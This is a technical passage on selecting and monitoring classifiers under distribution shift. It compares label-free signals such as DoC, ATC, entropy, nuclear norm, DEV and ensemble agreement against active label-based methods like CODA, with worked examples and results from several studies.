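The score-distance rule uses the same score histograms as DoC and ATC, but it leaves out the known accuracy at home and the direction of the change. In the earlier invented examples with calibrated candidates, the rule could not separate A from B, whose scores had moved equally far in opposite directions, and it ranked D above the far more accurate E. DoC gets both choices right because it estimates the accuracies of A and B correctly and puts E at least 19 points above D.

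A provider could make this change without collecting new data. Cross-validation in step 2 of the rule already gives each candidate's home accuracy and mean score, and step 3 gives its mean score in the new home. A few lines of code would replace the distance in step 4 with the DoC or ATC estimate and deploy the candidate with the highest estimate. The twelve-home study tested only unsigned distances, so its results don't show how much this would have helped.

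The gain might have been small, because the direction of the change does little to separate the candidates if nearly all their scores fall in a new home. A model's accuracy in its own home can also mislead, because a hard home can make a good model look weak. Model 9 transferred best of the twelve but did worst in its own home during the test period. A provider, however, would have used its accuracy from the first month, which was higher.

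Like the rule, signed estimates miss a drop in accuracy when a model's scores do not react to the change in the data. In the earlier example of a new kind of camera, DoC still estimates an accuracy of 0.95 for the model that used only packet sizes, and ranks it above the more accurate model that also used timing.

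## Can label-free signals rank competing models?

To choose which of several models to deploy, a developer has to rank them on a single unlabelled dataset. Researchers have proposed many signals for this, with very uneven results. A signal ranked hundreds of image classifiers almost correctly in one comparison, but in another, a signal repeatedly selected models that did no better than guessing.

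### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

A model's scores depend on its design and training as well as its accuracy. If two random forests make the same predictions but the trees in one stop splitting early, that forest gives lower scores because its leaves are larger and more mixed. A neural network often grows more confident as training continues, even after its accuracy has stopped improving. A ranking of such models by mean confidence therefore partly reflects their training settings.

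Raw logits are even harder to compare across networks. *Average energy*, which ranked models worst of the 12 signals that Deng and colleagues tested, depends on log Σ e^q, where the sum runs over the logits q of all classes. Adding 5 to every logit raises this logarithm by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels the shift. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have very different energies.

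### Confidence and spread

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a prediction is, using all the class probabilities instead of only the highest:

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ

The entropy of a model's predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. To rank models, a developer averages each model's entropy over the new data and prefers the model with the lowest average.

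Both entropy and mean confidence favour a model that confidently gives every record the same label. The *nuclear norm* also takes into account how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Write a model's probabilities as a matrix with a row for each of n records and a column for each of k classes. The singular values σ of this matrix measure how much it contains along each of its independent directions. The signal is their sum, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1:

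nuclear norm = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √( min(n, k) · n )

Take four records, two classes and three invented models:

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain, two records in each class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: certain, all four records in one class | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C: 50% for each class every time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

A's two columns don't overlap and each has length √2, so both singular values are √2. Their sum is √8, which scales to 1. B has only one nonzero column, with length 2, so its scaled norm is 2/√8, or about 0.71. The nuclear norm therefore separates A from B, which confidence and entropy cannot do. A high norm still doesn't mean that the predictions are right, since A would have the same norm if it had swapped the two classes.

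Deng and colleagues tested how well the signals rank models on 13 image datasets that differ from the training data. The models included 180 networks trained on ImageNet, 90 models that match images to text, 65 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 45 classifiers of tissue slides (Camelyon17), and 66 classifiers of animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam). The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and the models' true performance, which is 1 if the signal puts the models in the right order and 0 if the two are unrelated. "Spread alone" is the entropy of the average prediction, which ignores how confident individual predictions are. The last column averages the correlations across the three groups of datasets.

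| Signal | ImageNet-V2 | CIFAR-10, noise | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DoC | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| ATC | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spread alone | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| COT | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

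DoC takes each model's mean confidence and subtracts its overconfidence on the old data. On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs much like the original ones, this raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.99. Most of the difficulty in comparing the models' scores there came from a bias already visible in the old data. The correction helps little on noisy images and hurts on Camelyon17, presumably because overconfidence changes by different amounts in different models.

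The nuclear norm is the most dependable signal in this comparison, although it is rarely the best on a single dataset. It may be more dependable than mean confidence partly because a shift often leads a model to put too many records into a few classes, which mean confidence does not measure.

### What unequal classes do to the nuclear norm

A preference for evenly spread predictions causes trouble when the true classes are uneven. If every prediction is certain and the dataset is large, the formula reduces to

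nuclear norm = (√s₁ + … + √sₖ) / √k

where sⱼ is the share of records that the model assigns to class j. Suppose that 90% of the records in a new home come from a speaker and 10% from a plug. A perfect model has a nuclear norm of (√0.9 + √0.1)/√2 ≈ 0.89. A model that confidently assigns half the records to each device has a norm of 1, although at least 40% of its predictions are wrong.

Like COT, the nuclear norm became less reliable in Deng and colleagues' test once the ratio of the rarest class to the most common one fell below 0.4. They tested one fixed network on many datasets, so the result doesn't directly show how well the nuclear norm ranks different models. On iWildCam, whose 182 classes are very uneven, the nuclear norm still ranked models well, while spread alone tended to reverse their order. All the candidates were tested on the same uneven data, and better ones may have recognised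 more of the rare species. In the twelve homes, the ratio was far below 0.4, so a provider would have to test the nuclear norm on labelled homes before relying on it.

A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee a good choice of model. The correlation depends on the order of all the candidates, including many that nobody would deploy, and a high value is easier to achieve when the candidates differ a lot in accuracy. Deng and colleagues therefore also used a correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. By that measure, ATC was slightly ahead of the nuclear norm on the ImageNet group (0.92 against 0.90) but far behind on the group with Camelyon17 and iWildCam (0.39 against 0.75).

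### Reusing the old labels

Accuracy on held-out data from the old environment is the simplest signal. It compares models fairly only if they are all tested on the same data, but per-environment models are each tested on data from their own environment.

*Importance-weighted validation* also uses the old labels, but applies importance weighting, so that old records typical of the new environment count for more. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first presented at a conference in 2019, proposes a version for neural networks called *deep embedded validation* (DEV):

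1. Take each record's features f from inside the candidate network, where old and new data usually differ less than in the raw inputs.
2. Train a small classifier to tell old records from new ones by these features.
3. Turn its output into a weight, w = (n_old / n_new) · P(new | f) / P(old | f), where n_old and n_new are the numbers of records it trained on.
4. Average w times the loss over held-out old records. This estimates the loss on the new data.

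With equal numbers of old and new records, an old record gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the small classifier gives it an 80% probability of being new. The estimate requires exact weights and, like all importance weighting, covariate shift and overlap.

A few large weights can make the estimate very noisy. If 990 of 1,000 held-out records have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5, the average weight is 1, as it should be, but those ten records carry about half the total weight. One more mistake among them raises the estimated error by about five percentage points.

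DEV reduces this noise with a *control variate*, a quantity whose true average is known. Here that quantity is the weight, whose true average is 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.2 and larger weights go with larger weighted losses, the estimate is probably too high, so DEV lowers it. The best correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weight and the weighted loss. With a correlation of 0.9, about a fifth of the variance remains.

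DEV has a disadvantage when it compares many models. It computes separate weights from each network's features, so errors in the weights don't cancel in the comparison as they might if all the candidates shared one set. If one network's features separate old from new records almost perfectly, nearly all its old records have weights close to zero. The control variate can scale the estimate back up, but the result then depends on the few records with the largest weights. With 200 candidates, the model with the lowest estimated loss may well be one whose loss was greatly underestimated by chance.

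### Agreement with the other candidates

The signals so far assess each model separately, whereas *ensemble agreement* uses the other candidates as a substitute for labels. One such method, EnsV, averages the class probabilities of all the candidates for each record, takes the most probable class as the consensus, and selects the model that agrees with the consensus most often. A version that counts votes also works for models that return a class without a score.

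How far agreement can mislead depends on how often the consensus is wrong. Call that share e. Wherever the consensus is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so

|agreement − accuracy| ≤ e

Two models whose accuracies differ by more than 2e must therefore be ranked correctly. To guarantee the right ranking when one model leads by four points, the consensus has to be right more than 98% of the time. A consensus would be unlikely to have reached that accuracy in the twelve homes, where even the pooled model was wrong about 18% of the time. If it had, the provider could have deployed the consensus itself.

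In practice the signal can work with a much worse consensus if the candidates make different mistakes, but it fails when most of them share an error. Suppose five candidates each classify 72 of 80 ordinary records correctly and make different mistakes, so that the consensus gets all 80 right. Another 20 records come from a new kind of camera, which four candidates mistake for a speaker and the fifth recognises.

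| Candidate | Accuracy | Agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| The fifth | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The consensus labels the new cameras as speakers, so the only model that has learned to recognise them looks like the worst. Adding more candidates doesn't help if they were trained on the same data or started from the same pretrained network, because they may make the same mistake.

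### Six choices from the same candidates

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* compares these signals on DomainNet126, which shows 126 kinds of object in photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches. Each of its 12 tasks pairs labelled training pictures in one style with unlabelled pictures in another. For each task, the researchers trained networks with ten domain adaptation algorithms and saved each network at 20 stages of training, giving 200 candidates.

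The table gives the *selection regret*, which is the best candidate's accuracy minus the selected candidate's, in percentage points. The averages and maxima cover all 12 tasks.

| Signal | Photos to sketches | Photos to clipart | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old data | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| DEV | 4.6 | 49.3 | 17.5 | 49.3 |
| Entropy | 3.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
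| Ensemble agreement (EnsV) | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| CODA before any labels | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

CODA, the paper's own method, uses a few labels to choose a model. Before it uses any, it compares each model with the consensus class by class and calculates how likely each model is to be the best.

No signal is best in every task. Accuracy on the old data beats entropy in 10 of the 12 tasks, but entropy comes first in the photograph-to-clipart task. DEV, which has the most elaborate theory, loses more than 25 points in four tasks.

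The nuclear norm's poor result seems to contradict Deng and colleagues. The paper describes its baseline as selecting the *minimum* nuclear norm, when it should select the maximum, but this is probably a mistake in the description. In seven of the 12 tasks, the baseline has exactly the same regret as choosing the lowest entropy, as one would expect if it had selected confident models with a high norm.

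A better explanation is that some candidates were trained to optimise the signal itself. One of the ten algorithms, batch nuclear-norm maximisation, adjusts the network to raise the nuclear norm on the new data, and others reward confident or varied predictions. A high norm may then reflect which algorithm was used more than how accurate the resulting model is. The ImageNet networks in the other comparison were not trained to raise their norm on the test images.

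The results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, vary even more. On iWildCam, ensemble agreement had a regret of 0.9 points, compared with 9.8 for accuracy on the old data. On Camelyon17, agreement did worse, with a regret of 13.1 points compared with 4.3 for accuracy on the old data. CODA's starting point, which also relies on the ensemble's consensus, had a regret of 11.3 points on Camelyon17.

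The number of classes could be part of the reason. Camelyon17 has two, so any two models that are wrong about the same slide agree. On iWildCam, two wrong models may predict different species, since there are 181 wrong ones for each image. Agreement also did badly on RTE, a two-class language task, with a regret of 14.8 points. But its regret was only about one point on two other two-class language tasks, so having two classes is not enough to make it fail.

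The choice of tasks was somewhat unfavourable to old accuracy. The researchers aimed to keep only the WILDS tasks where the regret from choosing by old accuracy was more than one point, because choosing a model would be too easy on the others. On the two datasets they dropped, the regret was only 0.1 points.

### How much accuracy is lost without labels?

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 label-free signals on medical images. The researchers trained over 80,000 networks for 11 transfers between datasets, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from a different study or pneumonia in X-rays from other patients. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

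The best available network averaged 84.5%. Even the best signal for each transfer chose networks that scored 6.4 points lower on average and 10.6 points lower in one case. A hospital could expect a larger gap, because it would need labels to find the best signal for its transfer. In a test of four network architectures on one transfer, the gap ranged from 6.1 to 10.6 points.

Choosing the network with the lowest entropy failed almost completely in four transfers between brain-scan datasets. The selected networks had a balanced accuracy of 50% in three transfers and 53% in the fourth. A network that labels everyone healthy with complete confidence has an entropy of zero but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

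A signal that works for one algorithm can mislead for another. In a transfer between two kinds of eye image, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy among the networks of one algorithm and −0.42 among those of another. Pooling networks from different algorithms can also weaken a signal. In one brain-scan transfer, the loss on the old data had a correlation of 0.57 within a single algorithm, but −0.04 when the ten best-scoring networks from each algorithm were pooled. Part of this drop may come from keeping only networks with good scores, since narrowing the range of a signal usually weakens its correlation.

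A signal that ranks networks better does not always select a better one. In the same transfer, a signal whose correlation with accuracy was 0.24 selected a network with 81.0% accuracy, while another with a correlation of only 0.16 selected one with 83.2%.

In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, the same group (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve selection by combining signals with agreement. Their method uses each of the 13 signals to pick one network from every algorithm. It then averages the predictions of these networks, uses the average in place of the missing labels, and selects the network that agrees with it most.

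| Selection over seven transfers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single signal | 81.5% |
| Agreement with all networks | 83.0% |
| Agreement with networks nominated within each algorithm | 84.5% |
| Best network, chosen with labels | 90.8% |

Half of the three-point gain over the best single signal comes from plain agreement with all the networks, which is essentially what EnsV measures. The nominations add the other half, but only if every algorithm is represented. Accuracy was 81.7% when each signal nominated a network from the whole pool. The researchers suggest that signals may then mostly nominate networks whose training objective resembles the signal, which would also fit the nuclear norm's poor result on DomainNet126.

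A hospital could also average the networks' predictions instead of choosing a single network. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, this gave 78.0%, almost as much as using the best signal in each transfer. But averaging also includes the predictions of poor networks, and in one X-ray transfer it reached only 55.1%, while the network selected using the best signal reached 74.9%.

These problems aren't limited to images. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, tested signals on 51 transfers that also covered text, tables and brain signals, mostly with simpler classifiers than deep networks. They measured the ordinary correlation between each signal and accuracy on the new data:

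| Signal | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Validation with labels from the new data | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV, entropy and a signal based on neighbouring predictions | 0.06 or less |

*Circular validation* adapts a classifier to the new data and uses it to predict the labels there. It then treats these predictions as true labels, adapts a second classifier back to the old data, and checks that classifier's predictions against the old labels. This requires training everything twice, so a developer cannot apply it to finished models alone. *MixVal* blends pairs of new records and checks whether the predictions for the blends are consistent with those for the originals.

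A correlation of 0.71 leaves a lot of uncertainty. When circular or importance-weighted validation gave a score close to 1, the actual accuracy was anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The correlations also pool all datasets, so a signal could correlate well with accuracy by separating easy datasets from hard ones, even if it couldn't rank the models on any of them. Lalou and colleagues found that some adaptation methods lost up to ten points of accuracy when their settings were chosen using a label-free signal.

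### Similar inputs and proxy environments

A developer can also look for the seen environment that most resembles the new one and use the model trained there. To measure the resemblance, the developer can train a classifier to tell records from the two environments apart. If it does little better than guessing, their inputs are similar. A random forest could use all 28 features of a flow record, which avoids the nearly empty bins that make histograms of many features impractical.

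This cannot distinguish between models trained on the same data, so it would be useless for choosing among the 200 networks of a DomainNet126 task. It suits models trained on separate environments, but it would react to differences that don't affect accuracy. It also assumes that the most similar home supplies the best model, but even home 5's own model was not the best one for home 5.

A *proxy environment* is a third environment, with labels, that stands in for the new one. The developer tests every candidate there and keeps the most accurate. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives the example of VisDA, a competition in recognising real objects after training on synthetic images. The organisers could not publish the test labels, and the training images were too different from the test images to be a good guide, so they released a labelled set, different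 from both, for choosing models.

A proxy has real labels, so it can expose confident mistakes and errors that all the candidates share, if those also occur in the proxy. Its ranking is useful only if the candidates come in roughly the same order in the target environment. Testing each home's model in the other labelled homes already uses those homes as proxies, and this would have beaten the score distances in one split of the twelve-home study.

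The provider could also use its labelled homes to decide which label-free signal to trust. The medical results are discouraging here, because the best signal changed from one transfer to another, even among brain scans.

### Did any of these studies test the score-distance rule?

None of the comparisons above includes the distance between a model's new scores and its own reference distribution. The most similar signals are DoC, which uses the change in mean confidence, and COT, which compares predictions with a fixed mix of classes. The good results for COT and the nuclear norm therefore don't support the rule, and the failures of entropy and DEV don't directly count against it.

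The rule leaves out each candidate's home accuracy, which DoC and ATC use. Results for home accuracy allow an informed guess about the effect. When all the candidates come from the same environment, the rule discards useful information, since choosing by home accuracy alone had an average regret of only 2.4 points on DomainNet126. The loss may be smaller for per-environment models, whose home accuracies are hard to compare.

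Adding the rule to an existing benchmark would require collecting more model outputs. The collection published with *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* covers over 3,500 models, but it stores their predictions only on the new data, and the rule also needs their scores on held-out data from the environments where they were trained. For ten of the 26 tasks, the collection contains only predicted classes, not scores. For the other 16, researchers would have to run the models again on the held-out data.

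## How many labels would settle the choice?

Choosing a classifier by score distance avoids the need to label data from the new environment. The benefit depends on how many labels a direct comparison would need, which can be fewer than a hundred for two models.

The cost of a label also depends on the application. A hospital may have to pay a specialist to examine every image, so it pays per label. In the twelve-home study, the recording made inside each home was enough to label all of that home's records, so an internet provider pays mostly per home.

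### Only disagreements count

Two models are both right or both wrong on any record where they agree, so comparing their accuracy requires labels only for the records where they disagree. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026), those labels were enough to choose between the candidates by accuracy in all 108 comparisons.

To find how many records are needed, draw them at random and give each a value of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the accuracy gap, g. Their squares average d, the share of records on which exactly one model is right, so their variance is d − g². With n independent records, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √((d − g²)/n). It equals the gap when

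n = 1.96² · (d − g²) / g² ≈ 3.84 · (d − g²) / g²

If d is 0.10 and g is 0.03, n is about 420. The models disagree on about 42 of those records, and only those need labels. With more than two classes, the models can also disagree when both are wrong. Those records need labels too, because nobody can recognise them in advance.

If the margin equals the true gap, the measured gap exceeds it only about half the time, because the measured gap varies around the true one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for a higher chance of detecting the gap. For an 80% chance (80% power), the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of records needed. The table assumes that on 10% of records exactly one model is right, and that the models never give different wrong answers.

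| Accuracy gap | Records (labels), margin equal to gap | Records (labels), 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 (15) | 310 (31) |
| 3 points | 420 (42) | 860 (86) |
| 2 points | 960 (96) | 1,950 (195) |
| 1 point | 3,840 (384) | 7,840 (784) |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. In a simulation from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 records gave a power of about 25% and 2,000 gave nearly 80%, which is consistent with the two-point row.

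The formula is less reliable when there are only a few labelled records on which exactly one model is right. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses an exact test instead. With 20 such records, the test reaches 80% power only if the better model is the right one 80% of the time. With six, that rises to 96%. If such records make up 10% of the data, an 80 to 20 split means that the models' accuracies differ by six percentage points.

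### What raises the number

Repetitive flow records increase the number of labels needed. If the 420 records came in groups of ten, and the values within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would multiply the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 2,300. Kotawala found a similar effect in a ranking of language models based on 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power, and this rose to six when Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related.

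The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to look best by luck. Six candidates form 15 pairs, and a strict correction for 15 comparisons raises the number of records needed from 420 to about 950. Checking after every label and stopping once the result looks significant also produces false winners. In Kotawala's analysis, a test that stays valid however often someone checks needs a threshold about twice as high.

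In the twelve-home study, rare device types appear to count as much towards accuracy as busy ones. A random sample of 1,000 records from a home would probably contain none from the bathroom scale, so a provider would need far more records to compare the models fairly.

Second, the study accepts a prediction only if its score is high enough. Records on which two models agree can then matter, because the same wrong prediction may score high enough under one model but not the other. Kuboyama tested a related measure, which gives an error more weight the higher the model's confidence is relative to its other predictions. Under this measure, labelling only the records on which the models disagreed settled none of the 108 choices. The smallest set of labels that would settle a choice covered 56–57% of the records on average.

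### Choosing takes fewer labels than proving

A provider that has to deploy one of two models doesn't need proof that its choice is better. If the gap between the models is again three points and the provider draws only 100 records, about ten will need labels. Deploying whichever model leads, and tossing a coin if they tie, picks the better one about 83% of the time. The average loss is 0.17 × 3 ≈ 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for a coin toss alone.

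In this invented case, ten labels therefore recover about two thirds of what a random choice loses. In the twelve homes, the best distance measure recovered about a fifth under daily selection.

### Choosing which records to label

Active model selection tries to save more labels by picking the records that are most useful for telling the candidates apart. CODA, the method from *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, works as follows:

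1. **Start from agreement.** Compare each candidate with the consensus of all the candidates to get a first estimate of its confusion matrix. The estimate has a low weight, and CODA blends it with a default assumption that a model gets half of each class right.
2. **Calculate each candidate's chance of being the best.** The entries of the confusion matrices are uncertain, so each candidate has a range of plausible accuracies. CODA calculates the probability that its accuracy exceeds all the others'.
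3. **Pick a record.** For each unlabelled record, try every possible label and calculate how the probabilities from step 2 would change. Choose the record whose label is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most.
4. **Get the label and update.** For each candidate, add a small amount to the matrix entry for the true class and the class it predicted. Return to step 2 until the labels run out, then deploy the candidate most likely to be the best.

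The uncertainty in step 3 is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities of being the best. If two candidates are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose a record's label would move the probabilities to 80% and 20%, in favour of whichever candidate classified the record correctly. The entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, so the label would provide 0.28 bits of information. A label that would leave the probabilities at 50% each would provide no information about which candidate is best.

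Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks.

Its advantage on the 12 DomainNet126 tasks came mainly from the first step. The table shows the average selection regret on these tasks, in percentage points. ModelSelector is an earlier method from *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2025). It raises a candidate's probability by a fixed factor each time the candidate predicts a label correctly.

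| Method | No labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| ModelSelector | – | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Records drawn at random | – | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The first 50 labels did not improve CODA's average regret, and labelling 100 randomly chosen examples gave a slightly worse average than CODA had without any labels. Labels helped much more where the candidates' consensus was misleading. On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides, 50 labels reduced CODA's regret from 11.3 points to 0.6, but labelling random examples did just as well, at 0.5. On the language task RTE, CODA's regret fell from 14.8 points to zero.

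More labels can also make CODA's choice worse. On CoLA, another two-class language task, its regret was 0.4 points after 50 labels and 56 points after 100. It had switched to a model that gave every sentence the same label, because CODA overestimated how evenly balanced the two classes were. Random sampling had a regret of 2.9 points after 100 labels. CODA also did badly on the online comments of CivilComments, where the best model correctly labelled 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one.

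In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in an independent test. Their candidates were classifiers produced by almost 17,000 runs of training programs, some written by people and some by AI agents. With at most 25 labels, active methods had much lower regret than label-free signals. Random labelling also did very well, and had the lowest average regret when the candidates came from human-designed programs. On one task, grading eye disease, CODA and ModelSelector found the best candidate with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels they switched to one that was 30% less accurate.

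A provider could guard against such a switch by also labelling some random records and checking the final choice on them. Accuracy on the actively chosen records is a poor check because CODA picks them for how well they separate the candidates, so they may not be typical.

Labels used for selection can't be used for training. Lin and colleagues compared training on all the labels and selecting without any to training on half and selecting with the other half. With random labelling, splitting the labels gained 26 points on the eye-disease images and 10 on a driving dataset, but lost one to six points on the other four datasets. Those datasets had few labels but no change of environment, so the result could differ for a new home.

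Later methods extend active selection to language models, whose answers don't come from a fixed list of classes. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, which requests reference answers for the examples where the most promising models give the least similar answers. Each model's probability of being the best then rises according to how closely its answer matches the reference. The paper's 2026 version reports that Select-LLM needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method on each of 23 datasets. On six of them, a simpler method that selects examples only by how much the models disagree did better at first.

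Select-LLM needs all the questions at the start. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for questions that arrive one at a time, and reports needing up to 72% fewer labels. The method is more likely to request a label when the models disagree and it is still unclear which one is best.

### Testing the rule without new labels

The test suggested earlier, which treats each seen home in turn as if it were unseen, uses only labels the provider already has. In detail, it works as follows:

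1. Set aside one home and train a pooled model on the others. Their per-environment models can stay as they are.
2. Apply the rule to the unlabelled records of the home that was set aside, and note which model it selects.
3. Use that home's labels to measure the accuracy of the selected model, the pooled model and every other candidate. The average over the candidates is the expected result of a random choice, and the highest value is the best possible one.
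4. Repeat this for every seen home and average the differences.

The provider needs to retrain the pooled model each time because the model would otherwise have learned from the test home's labels. If the provider tries four distance measures and reports the best one, the result will be too favourable. It should pick the measure using the other homes and test it on the home it set aside. The test records should also be later than those behind the reference distributions, as they were in the twelve-home study.

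Testing on only a few homes gives a rough result. Suppose the difference between the rule and the pooled model varies from home to home with a standard deviation of five points. The 95% margin for the average difference is then about six points with five homes and about two with 25. Five homes could therefore reveal a very bad rule but could not confirm a small advantage. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the tests share much of their training data.

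The test assumes that the next home resembles the seen homes about as much as they resemble each other. This would be reasonable if the provider had picked the seen homes at random from its customers, but the twelve households were volunteers with identical sets of devices. A stricter version of the test sets aside whole groups of homes at once, such as all those in one region. Even a good average result would not guarantee the right choice for any particular home.

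### Checking a model after deployment

Once a model is in use, the provider may want to know whether its accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a statistical test that needs no labels from the new environment:

1. On labelled data from the old environment, train a small model to predict whether each of the classifier's predictions is right. It uses 12 signals, including the highest probability, the entropy and the gap between the two most probable classes.
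2. Apply it to other labelled data from the old environment and to the unlabelled new data. The average for each dataset is an estimate of accuracy.
3. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable drop, and test whether the new average is more than m below the old one.

The test assumes that accuracy has fallen too far. The result is "suitable" if the data provide enough evidence against this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the estimated accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the margin is three percentage points, so the limit is 0.87, and the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 records from each environment, the new average is 2.2 standard errors above the limit, and the classifier passes at the 5% level. With 200 from each, it is only one standard error above, so the result is inconclusive.

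The guarantee depends on calibration in the new environment, the same assumption that limits the score-distance rule. If the estimates are accurate on the old data but five points too high on the new data, the margin should change from 3 to 3 − 5 = −2 points, so the new average would have to be at least two points higher than the old one. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring this error with a small labelled sample from the new environment, but they did not apply the correction in their experiments.

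The uncorrected test still did well on satellite images from different years and regions. In about 8,400 experiments where a classifier's accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the test never passed the classifier. But the full set of almost 29,000 experiments reused 46 batches of new data and three trained models, so it provides less evidence than that many independent experiments would. The method covers covariate shift but not label shift.

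It is also unsuitable for choosing among candidates because, like the score-distance rule, it compares each model only with its own past.

Labelling a random sample of records avoids the calibration assumption and works under any kind of shift. If a model is right about 80% of the time, around 170 independent labels are enough to estimate its accuracy with a one-sided 95% margin of five percentage points. The sample the provider labels has to include records on which all the candidates agree, because the candidates might all be wrong.
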